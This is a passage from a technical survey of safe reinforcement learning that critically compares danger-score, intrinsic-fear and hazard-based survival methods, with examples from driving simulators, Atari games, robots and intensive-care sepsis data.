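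Ye and colleagues trained both algorithms several times and chose four comparisons to show, two for each reward function. Plain DDPG eventually escaped its local optimum with the first reward but stayed trapped with the second. SO-DDPG also got stuck but escaped sooner with both rewards. They report that SO-DDPG needed about 600 episodes to converge, with deviations of up to about 400, while DDPG needed between 1,000 and more than 2,000. The slowest SO-DDPG runs therefore took about as long as the fastest DDPG runs.

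Four selected comparisons cannot separate the effect of the override from luck, because DDPG's results on the TORCS simulator vary a great deal from run to run. Lillicrap and colleagues trained DDPG on TORCS five times with the same settings. Some runs produced a car that could complete a circuit, and others learned nothing sensible. The average score was −393 and the best was 1,840.

The rules for ending an episode may also have put plain DDPG at a disadvantage. *End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist* (El Sallab, Abdou and colleagues, 2016) compared four setups on TORCS. Episodes ended when the car left the track, when it was stuck (moving at about 5 km/h or less after the first 100 steps), in either case, or in neither. The track counted as learned once the car completed 10 laps in one episode. The car learned fastest with neither rule and slowest with both, because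 every early ending cut short its exploration of the track. Ye and colleagues kept their ending rules on throughout, since the danger labels need a final step to count back from. They showed that the override speeds up learning when episodes can end early, but did not show that it beats DDPG without early endings.

Their charts show the highest total reward achieved during training and give no crash rates. A car that completes one drive and crashes on the next nine has the same maximum as a car that completes all ten. Total reward depends partly on survival, because a car that crashes early has little time to collect any. But under the first reward, a car that averages 100 km/h and crashes after 1,000 steps collects as much as one that averages 50 km/h for 2,000 steps. The charts would show the same value for both, although the survival proposition ranks the second car higher.

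The task was also a weak test of putting survival first, because crashing already lost plain DDPG a lot of reward. The reward is positive whenever the car moves forward, so it acts as a survival bonus of the kind described earlier. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that could have continued at 50 km/h loses about 5,000 in discounted future reward when it crashes. The agent never had to choose between a high reward and a safe drive, so the results are better evidence for faster learning on one track than for safer driving.

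Ye and colleagues also tested two other labels in place of the bell curve. Both assume that the cause of an early ending lies somewhere in the last fifth of the episode. In a 1,000-step episode, this is the last 200 steps, or 4 seconds at one action per update, compared with less than a second for the bell curve. SO-DDPG still converged quickly and steadily with both labels. They concluded that the method is not sensitive to the choice of label. However, the same result would appear if the danger score had little influence on when the override acted.

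### Comparing danger with speed

There is good reason to suspect this, because the override compares quantities with different units, a danger score between 0 and 1 and a reward that is a speed. The table gives the forward speed below which the override acts, for three danger scores and three ways of measuring the first reward.

| Danger score | Reward in km/h | Reward in metres per second | Reward as a fraction of 300 km/h |
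|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 km/h | 3.6 km/h | 300 km/h |
| 0.61 | 0.6 km/h | 2.2 km/h | 182 km/h |
| 0.14 | 0.1 km/h | 0.5 km/h | 41 km/h |

The second reward function suggests that Ye and colleagues used raw speed. If they had scaled the speed to lie between 0 and 1, 70 tanh(v cos θ / 70) would differ from v cos θ by less than 0.01%, and testing both would have been pointless. The software described by Loiacono and colleagues reports speed in km/h. *DDPG Keras Torcs* (2016), a public program from the same period by the GitHub user yanpanlau, divides the speed by 300 before passing it to the networks but calculates the reward from the raw speed. Nothing indicates that Ye and colleagues used this program, but it shows how a DDPG driver for TORCS could combine scaled inputs with an unscaled reward.

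With a reward in km/h, a car heading for a barrier at 100 km/h has a reward of about 100 and a danger score of at most 1, so the override does nothing. It acts only when the car is barely moving forward, or when the reward is negative because the car is rolling backwards or facing the wrong way. In the negative case it acts even if the danger score is zero. A mechanism meant to warn of crashes would then mostly disrupt the behaviour of a car that has stopped making progress. This would fit the reported results, in which the agent escaped from local optima sooner and the choice of label hardly mattered.

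Even this role may have been small. If Ye and colleagues used the same speed limit as El Sallab and colleagues to decide that a car was stuck, an episode would usually end when the car slowed to 5 km/h, before it was slow enough to trigger the override. The exceptions would be sudden stops and the first 100 steps, when the car is still pulling away from the start.

Rescaling the reward would let the override act at normal speeds, but it would not put survival first. Suppose the reward is the speed divided by 300. At 100 km/h the override acts once the danger score exceeds 0.33, which the label does about 30 steps before the end. At 200 km/h the score has to exceed 0.67, which the label does only about 18 steps before the end. The override therefore acts later for the faster car, even though that car needs more time to avoid a crash. A high reward in the last step makes the agent tolerate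 more danger, which the survival proposition was meant to rule out.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes when the override acts, though it would not change the best policy of an ordinary reinforcement learner. Using a fixed danger threshold instead would stop the override from depending on reward. Ye and colleagues mention a threshold condition alongside the comparison with reward in their general description, but their step-by-step procedure uses only the comparison.

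### When the opposite action is worse

The override can also do harm even when it acts at the right moment. In step 3 of the loop, the danger network scores the previous action, not the one the actor is now proposing. If the car drifts towards the right edge of the track, the danger score rises. If the actor then correctly proposes steering left, the override reverses this and steers the car right, off the track. If the car is heading straight for an obstacle and the actor proposes no steering, the override has no effect, because reversing a steering value of zero still gives zero.

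The override is also difficult to apply to the pedals. In the interface described by Loiacono and colleagues, steering runs from −1 (full right) to 1 (full left), so changing the sign gives a valid action. But the gas and brake pedals each run from 0 to 1, so a negative value is out of range. If the software treats negative values as zero, the override releases both pedals, so a car braking before a bend stops braking and a stationary car stays where it is. If a single number controls both pedals, with positive values for gas and negative ones for the brake, the override swaps them. This would make a car brake when it was wrongly accelerating, but also accelerate when it was rightly braking.

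The argument for taking the opposite action is that it helps the agent escape a poor policy. This is somewhat persuasive for training in a simulator, where a crash only wastes time, but it gives no reason to think that the opposite action is safe. Ye and colleagues let the designer choose the replacement action for each environment, so the method does not depend on using the opposite action, and other researchers have developed better-justified fallback actions.

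### What later work kept

The paper has had modest direct influence, with eight citations listed in the Australian National University's publication record for Ye and colleagues. Similar ideas have appeared without any visible link to it. Moazami and Doerschuk (2020), in *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning*, also give the last steps before a failure a danger score that rises towards 1, but they do not cite the 2017 paper. Their agent predicts the next state for every available action and takes the action whose predicted state has the lowest danger score. This avoids both the comparison with reward and the opposite action, although they tested it only on CartPole, a simple task in which a cart must keep a pole upright and survival is the only aim. In *“Feariosity”-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation*, Hu, Mo and colleagues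 describe a learning method for vehicles inspired by the balance between fear and curiosity in the brain.

Nanayakkara cites the 2017 paper and shares the aim of putting survival first, but describes his method as significantly different. His method uses neither the comparison with reward nor the opposite action.

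## Danger scores learned from the steps before a failure

Around the time the negative-avoidance function appeared, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues developed a danger score that changes what the agent learns instead of overriding its actions. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first released in 2016), they subtract the score from the value that the agent learns to predict. They call the method intrinsic fear because the penalty comes from a model inside the agent, not from the environment. The method addresses agents' tendency to learn to avoid a failure and later forget it, which a larger failure penalty does not solve.

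### Why a network forgets failures

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates the Q-function. Q-learning can also store its estimates in a table, with a separate entry for each state and action. The entry for walking off a cliff then changes only when the agent walks off again, whereas training a DQN on other states can change its estimate for walking off the cliff.

A DQN trains on random samples from a replay buffer. The buffer contains many failures early in training, but as the agent improves, newer experience with fewer failures replaces them. If the buffer holds 100,000 steps and the agent hasn't failed in the last 100,000, its training data contains no failures to learn from. Later updates may then raise the Q-values of dangerous actions until the agent fails again. Lipton and colleagues compare such an agent to a self-driving car that must hit a few pedestrians from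 time to time to remember that this is bad. Keeping all past experience only slows the forgetting, because failures still make up a shrinking share of the data. A larger penalty doesn't prevent it either, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the failures.

### How intrinsic fear works

The designer only has to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened, such as the loss of a life in a video game. The algorithm then adds two buffers and a second network to the DQN:

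1. The agent acts and stores each step in the replay buffer as usual.
2. When it reaches a catastrophe, the algorithm copies the last k states into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer. The number k is the fear radius. If the episode lasted fewer than k steps, all its states go into the danger buffer.
3. The fear model F, a neural network, trains on batches with equal numbers of danger states, labelled 1, and safe states, labelled 0. Its output F(s) lies between 0 and 1.
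4. The DQN trains on the replay buffer, with a penalty that depends on the next state s′:

target = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − λF(s′)

The weight λ, called the fear factor, is a number the designer chooses, not a Lagrange multiplier. If the step ends in a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. (The paper leaves γ out of the modified target, although its ordinary Q-learning target includes it.)

The danger buffer keeps every state added to it, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. Half of every batch used to train the fear model therefore consists of danger states, even if the agent has not failed for a million steps. The penalty remains after the failures have left the replay buffer.

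The fear penalty also starts before the failure, which reduces the problem of delayed penalties described earlier. With λ at 40, a radius of 5 and a perfect fear model, an agent that goes straight into a catastrophe is penalized 40 for each of the five danger states and 40 for the catastrophe, a total of 240 without discounting. Lipton and colleagues raise λ gradually from zero because they found that this made training more stable.

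### A limit on the lost reward

The penalty changes the agent's objective, so it could make the agent give up a lot of reward. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss, assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the best policy for the original task is in the danger zone with probability at most ε. Under these assumptions, the best policy with the fear penalty earns on average at most λε less reward per step than the original best policy.

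The proof starts by applying the fear penalties to the original best policy, which lowers its score by at most λε per step. The best policy for the penalised task scores at least as high under the same penalties, and removing them cannot lower its score.

When ε is 1%, the agent loses at most 0.005 per step with λ at 0.5, and at most 0.4 with λ at 40. If ε rises to 2.5% while λ stays at 40, the limit reaches 1, which is the whole range of the reward, so it guarantees nothing.

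The result therefore depends on the assumption that a good policy rarely comes near danger. This is doubtful in one of the paper's own examples, a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave. A shave slightly closer than the best one is catastrophic, so the best policy always works at the edge of the danger zone. A car in dense traffic is also constantly close to danger. The theorem also covers only the return and sets no limit on how often the agent fails.

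Another theorem shows that the loss caused by errors in the fear model shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. But the bound on the error rate includes the complexity (VC dimension) of the model class multiplied by 3,200. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, the bound falls below 100% only after 3.2 million examples, so the theorem gives no useful error rate for a network of realistic size.

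### Results on simple tasks and Atari games

Lipton and colleagues designed a task called Adventure Seeker to show the forgetting. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each step moves the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and gives a reward equal to the position. The player falls off at either end. An agent that starts in the middle and always moves right falls after about 50 steps, with a total reward of about 38. One that turns back at 0.9 can get almost 0.9 per step indefinitely. The DQN quickly learned to avoid falling, but with further training it ended up always moving right. With a fear radius of 5 and λ at 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs.

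In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the plain DQN kept failing at a constant rate. Intrinsic fear did far better, but only with a long enough radius. With a short one, some runs survived for millions of steps and others failed often. In the runs that failed often, the fear model gave a score above zero only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In the good runs, it often gave mildly dangerous states scores between 0.1 and 0.5. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20. However, a longer radius also labels more harmless states as dangerous and increases ε in the theorem.

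For three Atari games they counted every lost life as a catastrophe and used a radius of 5 and λ at 0.5. The agent with intrinsic fear scored higher in all three:

- In Asteroids, it also lost fewer lives.
- In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the plain DQN earned nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross.
- In Seaquest, where a diver shoots fish, it lost lives about as often as the plain DQN.

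The Freeway result is mainly evidence of faster learning. The game gives reward only for a complete crossing, so the fear penalty gives the agent something to learn from much earlier. For Seaquest, Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to trade lives for points. This is plausible because, with λ at 0.5 and a radius of 5, losing a life brings a total penalty of about 3, and enough points can outweigh any fixed penalty.

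### Replaying failures more often

Training the DQN itself on more failures would be a simpler remedy, but Lipton and colleagues saw no improvement over the plain DQN when they sampled catastrophic states more often. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), which compares live mice with simulated agents avoiding a predator, reports more mixed results. Prioritised replay, a standard method that repeats some experiences more often than others, sped up learning but hardly changed how the agents behaved. A buffer that overweighted bad experiences worked best when they made up 50% of the sample, in tests with five random seeds. How often the agent replays failures matters in some tasks, but these results don't show that replay alone can replace a danger score.

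Besides forgetting, agents can return to dangerous states because they underestimate the danger. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens in methods that limit a cost. These methods learn to estimate the future cost of each action, and they favour actions with low estimates while the agent is over its budget. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth, so it averages 9, and the agent on average underestimates the cost of the action it chooses. Gao and colleagues compared the estimates of two existing methods with the actual costs across 1,000 episodes and found that both methods' estimates were consistently too low.

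Their method, MICE, remembers states in which the agent incurred a cost and adds an extra cost to similar states. For a state at distances d from its ten nearest neighbours in the memory, the extra cost before rescaling is:

√(Σ 0.001 / (d² + 0.001))

A state identical to ten remembered ones gets an extra cost of 3.2, and one at a distance of 0.1 from all ten gets 0.95. The algorithm reduces the weight of this cost when the estimates become too high. Unlike the danger buffer of intrinsic fear, the memory holds only states that the previous version of the policy visited, so it corrects estimates for the current policy but does not preserve old failures.

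Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25 and six random seeds. It violated the limit much less than the other methods while earning similar or higher returns in most tasks, and on the four tasks with a speed limit it stayed within the limit throughout training. They also replaced the learned extra cost, which depends on where the danger is, with a constant that made the agent more pessimistic everywhere. This reduced returns, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

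### Survive: choosing the least dangerous next state

Moazami and Doerschuk's algorithm, Survive, has no Q-function and makes decisions without using reward. They argue that many steps are of little use for learning. In Pong, for example, the player's actions make no difference while the ball is travelling away, and the steps that matter are the ones just before a missed ball. They also expected a learned reward model to be unreliable near failure, where the reward can change from positive to negative between neighbouring states.

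If an episode fails at step T, Survive gives each state a danger label:

D(sₜ) = γ^(T−t) for the last H steps, and 0 for earlier steps

Here γ sets how quickly the label decreases with each step back from the failure. After each failure, the danger network trains on the last H states and an equal number of randomly chosen safe states. A separate network for each available action learns to predict the next state. The agent takes the action whose predicted next state has the lowest danger score. For example, if pushing the cart left leads to a score of 0.59 and pushing it right leads to 0.35, the agent pushes right. It also takes occasional random actions to keep exploring.

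On CartPole, Survive learned in far fewer steps than standard methods such as DQN and PPO (which adjusts the policy a little at a time), and its average reward was higher and more stable. The learned danger scores were lowest when the cart was near the centre and the pole was nearly upright and still.

CartPole cannot show how much reward this approach gives up, because the agent earns 1 for every step it survives, so the return is simply the length of the episode. On Adventure Seeker, a Survive agent would have no reason to climb. The danger label is zero far from both edges, so positions 0.3 and 0.8 get the same label, although the reward at 0.8 is more than twice as high. The choice of H matters for the same reason as the fear radius. The agent looks only one step ahead, so if the score stays at zero until the pole can no longer be saved, the prediction comes too late. Because the method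 uses one network per action, it does not directly apply to continuous actions such as steering.

### Learning fear from demonstrations

All of these agents have to fail before they can learn what danger looks like. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* by showing the agent examples of danger first. They used Sidewalk, a simulated scene that the agent sees only from its own position. Dangerous steps end the episode without any penalty, and the agent earns a reward only if it reaches a goal.

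The researchers recorded 38 short sequences that approach the danger within three actions and 38 that do not, and trained a neural network with a memory to tell them apart. While the agent trains with PPO, the network compares the agent's last three images with the recorded sequences. If the estimated probability that they match a dangerous sequence exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a penalty. Raising the threshold limits the penalty to close matches, so that a loose resemblance to the dangerous examples no longer triggers it.

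The table gives averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes, with a maximum of 150 steps per episode.

| Agent | Episode length (steps) | Fear penalty per episode | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 60.8 | 29.6 | 0.000 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 6.2 | 0.001 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 3.6 | 0.000 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 9.5 | 0.001 |

Sanchez and colleagues conclude that a low threshold makes the agent safer but limits what it does, which they compare to an anxiety disorder, and that a high threshold makes it explore more and find the goal more often. The results only partly support this. The middle threshold gave the longest episodes, although the difference from the low one is within the variation between runs. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent's episodes were shorter than with no fear at all. Reaching the goal also ends an episode,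 but with a reward of 0.001, the agent reached it far too rarely to explain the difference. None of the agents really solved the task. For comparison, an earlier method with access to a good policy averaged a reward of 0.77.

The agent whose danger scores were based on single images did worst because it received a penalty in nearly every situation, averaging about 0.5 per step. It could stop the penalties only by ending the episode, so it learned to do that. A mostly negative reward creates the same incentive.

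Intrinsic fear can have this problem too. On Adventure Seeker, with the fear factor λ set to 40, a fear score of 0.1 subtracts 4 from a per-step reward of at most 1. If the model gave every state that score, an agent that survived would get a net reward of −3 or lower at each step, which adds up to −300 or lower with a discount factor of 0.99. The penalty for falling off the hill is only 40, so the agent would do better to jump. A large fear factor therefore needs a model whose scores are very close to zero in safe states.

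### Fear in automated driving

In *Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to driving. They modelled their method, FNI-RL, on the amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to threats. They developed it at NTU in Singapore, which describes its fear signal as a combination of anticipated harm and uncertainty (NTU, 2024).

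FNI-RL trains two agents. The protagonist maximises reward while keeping its total fear below a limit, and an adversary tries to maximise that fear, which exposes the protagonist to dangerous situations that are rare in ordinary driving. The project's code page (TMIS-Turbo, *FNI-RL*) lists five simulated tasks: four at junctions without traffic lights and one long drive through mixed traffic. He et al. report fewer safety violations than other learning methods and performance comparable to that of 30 certified human drivers. NTU adds that the system was better than the human drivers at avoiding a car that suddenly cut into its lane.

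Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, object that fear in FNI-RL depends on the current state and not on the consequences of the chosen action. For example, a neighbouring car that is about to turn receives a similar fear score to one that is about to drive straight on if the two situations look alike. Their method predicts several steps ahead for each possible action and combines the predicted collision risk with the uncertainty of the prediction. It limits fear in the policy's training when fear is low, but when fear is high it switches to an emergency policy and replaces a risky action with a nearby safe one. The difference from FNI-RL may be smaller than the criticism suggests, because Rong and colleagues take their prediction networks from He and colleagues' work.

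In August 2026, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, presented a method called SAGE that uses fear both as a constraint and as a signal to ask for help. Several networks predict the next state and the probability ĉ of a safety violation. The fear score is:

F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂

Here σ̂ is the uncertainty of the predictions, rescaled to be comparable with ĉ, and β is a weight between 0 and 1. During training, a Lagrange multiplier keeps average fear below a target while the agent maximises return.

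If fear exceeds a threshold, an expert takes over for a short time. The expert can be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy. The threshold falls when the networks have recently predicted badly, so the expert takes over sooner in unfamiliar situations. The agent then learns from the expert's actions, giving more weight to those that its Q-function rates above the agent's own.

Hu and colleagues trained the agents on 400 scenarios from real traffic recordings and tested them on 100 others, with five random seeds. In adversarial versions of the scenarios, the surrounding vehicles behaved more dangerously. SAC and TD3 are standard algorithms without a fear signal.

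| Method | Collisions, normal traffic | Collisions, adversarial traffic | Success, adversarial traffic | Average speed, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% | 46.8% | 8.38 m/s |
| TD3 | 20.6% | 46.6% | 44.0% | 8.52 m/s |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% | 63.8% | 8.07 m/s |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% | 79.6% | 7.94 m/s |

SAGE had 70% fewer collisions than SAC in adversarial traffic and drove about 5% more slowly. Fear does not account for the whole difference, because SAGE also learned from an expert, while SAC and TD3 did not. SAC and TD3 also received a smaller penalty for crashing. Their reward added one point per unit of distance and subtracted only one point for a collision, while SAGE treated every violation as a terminal failure with a large penalty. FNI-RL is better evidence for the effect of fear, since it had a third fewer collisions than SAC in adversarial traffic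 without learning from an expert, although its adversary may have contributed.

Hu and colleagues also tested SAGE on a real wheeled robot, with 20 runs on each of four indoor courses. It reached the goal in all 80 runs, compared with 70 for HG-DAgger, 58 for a conventional path planner and 47 for SAC. HG-DAgger is the fairest comparison because it also learns from an expert's interventions. Even with no failures in 80 runs, SAGE's true failure rate could still be almost 4%. The researchers warn that the fear score may be wrong when sensors fail or the situation is very unusual, so the expert may take over too late or unnecessarily.

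### What the scores measure

Although several of these methods call their score fear, the numbers have different meanings and enter the agent's decisions at different points.

| Method | What raises the score | Where the score acts |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic fear | Similarity to states shortly before past catastrophes | Penalty in the Q-learning target |
| Survive | Closeness in time to a failure | Choice of every action |
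| MICE | Similarity to recent unsafe states | Extra cost in a constraint |
| Demonstrated fear | Similarity to demonstrated approaches to danger | Penalty above a threshold |
| FNI-RL | Anticipated harm and uncertainty | Constraint on the policy |
| SAGE | Predicted violations and uncertainty | Constraint on the policy and trigger for a takeover |

Suppose an episode fails at step 100. At step 95, five steps before the failure, the Survive label with gamma at 0.9 is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The intrinsic-fear label with a fear radius of 5 is 1, and the bell-curve label of Ye and colleagues is 0.97. At step 90, the Survive label is 0.35 and the intrinsic-fear label is 0. None of these labels depends on how likely the failure was.

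If the scores were calibrated probabilities, 59% of the states with a score of 0.59 would lead to failure within a stated period. Lipton and colleagues describe the output of their fear model as a probability of this kind, but the balanced training batches distort it. If 1% of the states an agent visits lie within the fear radius of a catastrophe, balancing raises that share to 50% in the batches. A state that leads to a catastrophe in 1% of visits then gets a score of 0.5, and one that does so in 10% of visits gets 0.92.

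A designer who knows the true share of danger states could correct for this. The danger buffer causes a harder problem because it also contains failures from every earlier policy. A state that led to many crashes early in training may still get a high score after the agent has learned to handle it. Keeping the old failures protects the agent from forgetting, but it makes the score a poor estimate of the agent's current risk.

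The algorithm cuts off the Survive label after H steps and trains on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states, so the label's average has no clear meaning. Without these two choices, the average would be the expected discounted penalty for failure, with a penalty of 1. This can be far lower than the probability of failing, as in the two-route example.

In SAGE, ĉ is meant as a probability, but the full fear score is not. If β is 0.5, the score is 0.3 when the predicted violation probability is 0.6 and the uncertainty is zero, and also when those two values are swapped.

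How much the scale of a danger score matters depends on how the score is used. Survive picks the lowest score, so only the order of the scores matters. Intrinsic fear subtracts its score, weighted by λ, from the reward, so doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ. A takeover threshold also depends on the scale. A designer who sets it at 0.3 cannot tell from that number how often the agent will crash while its score is below the threshold, and has to measure that rate separately.

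## Hazard functions and the probability of survival

Unlike the danger scores above, a hazard is a probability, so a designer can use it to calculate how likely the agent is to survive. Yoshida and Nanayakkara both made this probability the goal of training.

### From hazards to survival

The formula (1 − h)ⁿ assumes a constant hazard, but a patient's hazard changes with the state sₜ and the treatment aₜ in each hour t. For one particular sequence of states and treatments, the chance of surviving to the end is the product of the factors 1 − h(sₜ,aₜ), one for each hour. Chance also affects which states the patient passes through, so the survival probability under a policy is an average over the possible sequences:

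P(survival) = E[Π (1 − h(sₜ,aₜ))]

The symbol Π stands for a product, as Σ does for a sum. The average covers only the states of patients still alive at each step, because the factors 1 − h already account for the deaths.

Averaging across possible trajectories has to come after multiplying the hourly survival probabilities along each one. Suppose a patient has a 75% chance of settling into a stable state with a hazard of 1% per hour and a 25% chance of entering an unstable one with a hazard of 20% per hour. The probability of surviving ten hours is then 0.75 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.25 × 0.8¹⁰, or 71%. Averaging the hazards first gives 5.75% per hour and a survival probability of 55%, which is too low because unstable patients die early and those who remain are mostly stable.

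### Log survival as a reward

Standard reinforcement learning maximises a sum, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Yoshida therefore sets the reward at each step to the logarithm of the probability of surviving it:

rₜ = log P(alive at t + 1 | sₜ)

The reward is 0 when survival is certain, −0.01 when its probability is 99%, −0.69 at 50% and −4.6 at 1%. If the agent's actions always lead to the same sequence of states, the policy with the highest total reward also has the highest survival probability.

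When chance plays a part, the two goals can differ. The average of a logarithm is never higher than the logarithm of the average, a rule known as Jensen's inequality:

E[Σ log(1 − h)] ≤ log E[Π (1 − h)]

The agent's expected total reward is a lower bound on the logarithm of its survival probability. Raising the expected reward therefore raises the minimum survival probability, but the actual probability may rise or fall as long as it does not fall below that minimum.

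Yoshida derives the bound with a variational method, which replaces a difficult probability with an easier quantity below it. The method introduces a second policy and splits the log survival probability into the bound and a term that is never negative. This term measures how much the sequences produced by the second policy differ from those in which an agent following the original policy survives. The algorithm adjusts the second policy to raise the bound, then replaces the original policy with it. The bound then equals the expected sum of the log survival probabilities, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise.

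The bound can reverse the ranking of two actions. For example, one action always leads to a state where the probability of survival is 0.5. The other is equally likely to lead to a state where survival is certain or to one where its probability is 0.01.

| | Certain 0.5 | Gamble between 1 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival probability | 0.5 | 0.505 |
| Average log score | −0.69 | −2.30 |
| Survival probability with the same log score | 0.5 | 0.1 |

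An agent that maximises survival takes the gamble, but one that maximises the log score takes the certain 0.5 chance of survival, because the log score gives great weight to the branch where death is nearly certain. A designer might want this if the agent treated many patients and had to avoid leaving any of them with almost no chance. That is a preference about how to distribute risk, and it means fewer patients survive on average.

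Yoshida tested the reward in a grid of nine cells. The agent could move in four directions or eat. One object was food and another was poison, and the agent did not know which was which. Its battery started at 60, lost 1 point per step and gained 5 from food. The probability of surviving a step was:

exp(−(battery − 60)² / 1000), halved if the agent had eaten poison

The agent was safe at a battery level of 60. At 50 or 70 it had a 90% chance of surviving the step, and at 40 or 80 a 67% chance, so eating too much was as dangerous as eating too little. An agent that never ate would have had roughly an even chance of lasting 12 steps. Yoshida trained the agent with Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm, and tested it for 1,000 episodes after every 1,000 episodes of training. The agent's median survival time grew as it learned to keep the battery near 60, and it ate a median of zero poison objects.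 An agent that acted at random did not last beyond 25 steps.

In Yoshida's test, an agent can increase its total reward by dying early, because the reward is never positive and each episode ended at death. The earlier example of a crash that ends the step penalties has the same problem. Eating poison brings a penalty of 0.69 and halves the agent's chance of facing the later penalties, so it increases the expected total once those penalties are expected to exceed about 1.4. The derivation avoids this problem because its sum covers a fixed number of steps. The problem probably did not show up in the grid because an agent with a battery near 60 has almost no penalties to escape.

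The agent also received the true survival probability at every step. In a hospital, nobody knows it.

### The survival Q-function

In Nanayakkara's method for intensive care, the survival Q-function is the probability that a patient leaves the unit alive, given that treatment a comes first and the best treatments follow. It satisfies the recursion:

Q(s,a) = (1 − h(s,a)) E[max Q(s′,a′)]

The value is 1 once the patient is released and 0 once the patient dies. If the hazard h over the next hour is 0.02 and the best treatment after that gives a 90% chance of leaving alive, the value now is 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.88. The formula is the Bellman equation with no rewards before release and 1 − h in place of the discount factor. A programmer can therefore adapt an existing deep Q-learning algorithm by changing one line.

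A value of 0.88 has a plain medical meaning, which Nanayakkara considers one of the method's main advantages. The usual approach gives a reward of 1 for release and −1 for death and discounts both, so its values mix the chance of survival with the length of the stay. Patients in the experiment below stayed about 141 hours on average, and the experiment's discount factor of 0.999 shrinks the reward for a release that far away to 0.87. The penalty for a death shrinks in the same way, so the agent gains by postponing a death it cannot prevent.

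If an agent receives a reward of 1 when a patient is released and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, its Q-function is already the probability of survival, so the objective does not need a hazard function. A hazard model helps the agent learn because it provides information about the patient's condition every hour, while release and death come only at the end of a stay.

Nanayakkara proves that repeated updates converge to a single answer if the hazard in every state before release stays above some fixed positive number, because every update then multiplies the largest error by a factor below 1. To see why the condition matters, suppose one treatment leads to release with probability 0.9, and waiting has no hazard and leaves the patient in the same state. The equation for waiting is Q(wait) = max(Q(wait), 0.9). Any number from 0.9 upwards satisfies it, so an agent that starts with an estimate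 of 1 never corrects it. With a hazard of 0.001 for waiting, the only solution is 0.899. A small risk at every hour is a reasonable assumption for patients in intensive care, but less so for a robot that can safely stand still.

### Counting death twice

The recursion is exact only if the next state s′ comes from the patients who survive the hour. Suppose 10% of patients in some state die within the hour and the rest go home, so the survival probability is 0.9. Among survivors, the next state always has a value of 1, so the recursion gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the patients who died are also included, with a value of 0, the average value of the next state falls to 0.9. The recursion then gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is too low because the deaths reduce the value twice, through the hazard and through the next state.

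Nanayakkara's formula averages over all next states, including death. Training on patient records can have the same effect. If patients who died get a target of 0 in their last hour, and similar patients who lived get a target already multiplied by 1 − h, the average target is again 0.81.

Over a whole stay, the double count squares the survival probability of each sequence of states. Squaring does not change the ranking of options whose survival probabilities are certain, but it favours gambles. For example, an even gamble between survival probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 averages 0.475, which is worse than a certain 0.5. After squaring, the gamble scores 0.41 and the certain option 0.25. Yoshida's logarithm has the opposite effect, penalising gambles too heavily.

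The designer can correct this either by keeping the factor 1 − h and leaving deaths out of the average, or by keeping the deaths and dropping the factor. The second option discards the hazard model's hourly information.

### The sepsis experiment

Nanayakkara tested the method on records of 18,472 adults with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the public MIMIC-III database. Of these patients, 1,828 died in intensive care. The agent chose among nine treatments, which combined three levels of intravenous fluids with three levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The data excluded patients who died in hospital after leaving intensive care, so every release from intensive care counted as a success.

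A neural network learned the hazard by predicting whether a patient would die within the next hour, given the patient's state and treatment. Only 0.07% of the states were deaths, so a network that always predicted survival would have been right 99.93% of the time. Nanayakkara therefore oversampled patients who had died. For each of these patients, the network received the final state half of the time and a random state otherwise.

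Like the balanced batches in intrinsic fear, this resampling inflates the estimates. Sampling patients who died in proportion to their share of the data would already have made about 5% of the network's examples deaths, 70 times the true share, and Nanayakkara sampled these patients more often than that. The paper describes no step that scales the outputs back to true hazards, and without one the survival Q-values are not probabilities of leaving alive.

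The survival method's values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, were clearly lower for patients who later died than for those who survived. But with the usual rewards for release and death, the median value for patients in their last 24 hours of life was above 0.75. The comparison somewhat favours the survival method, because its hazard model was trained directly on which patients were about to die. Recognising a dying patient is also different from choosing a treatment. Nanayakkara notes that an agent can overestimate every value and still rank the treatments correctly.

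The recommendations differed greatly from what the clinicians had done:

| Treatment in a given hour | Survival method | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fluids nor vasopressors | 59.9% | 27.8% |
| Fluids only | 21.8% | 55.5% |
| Vasopressors only | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Both | 14.5% | 14.2% |

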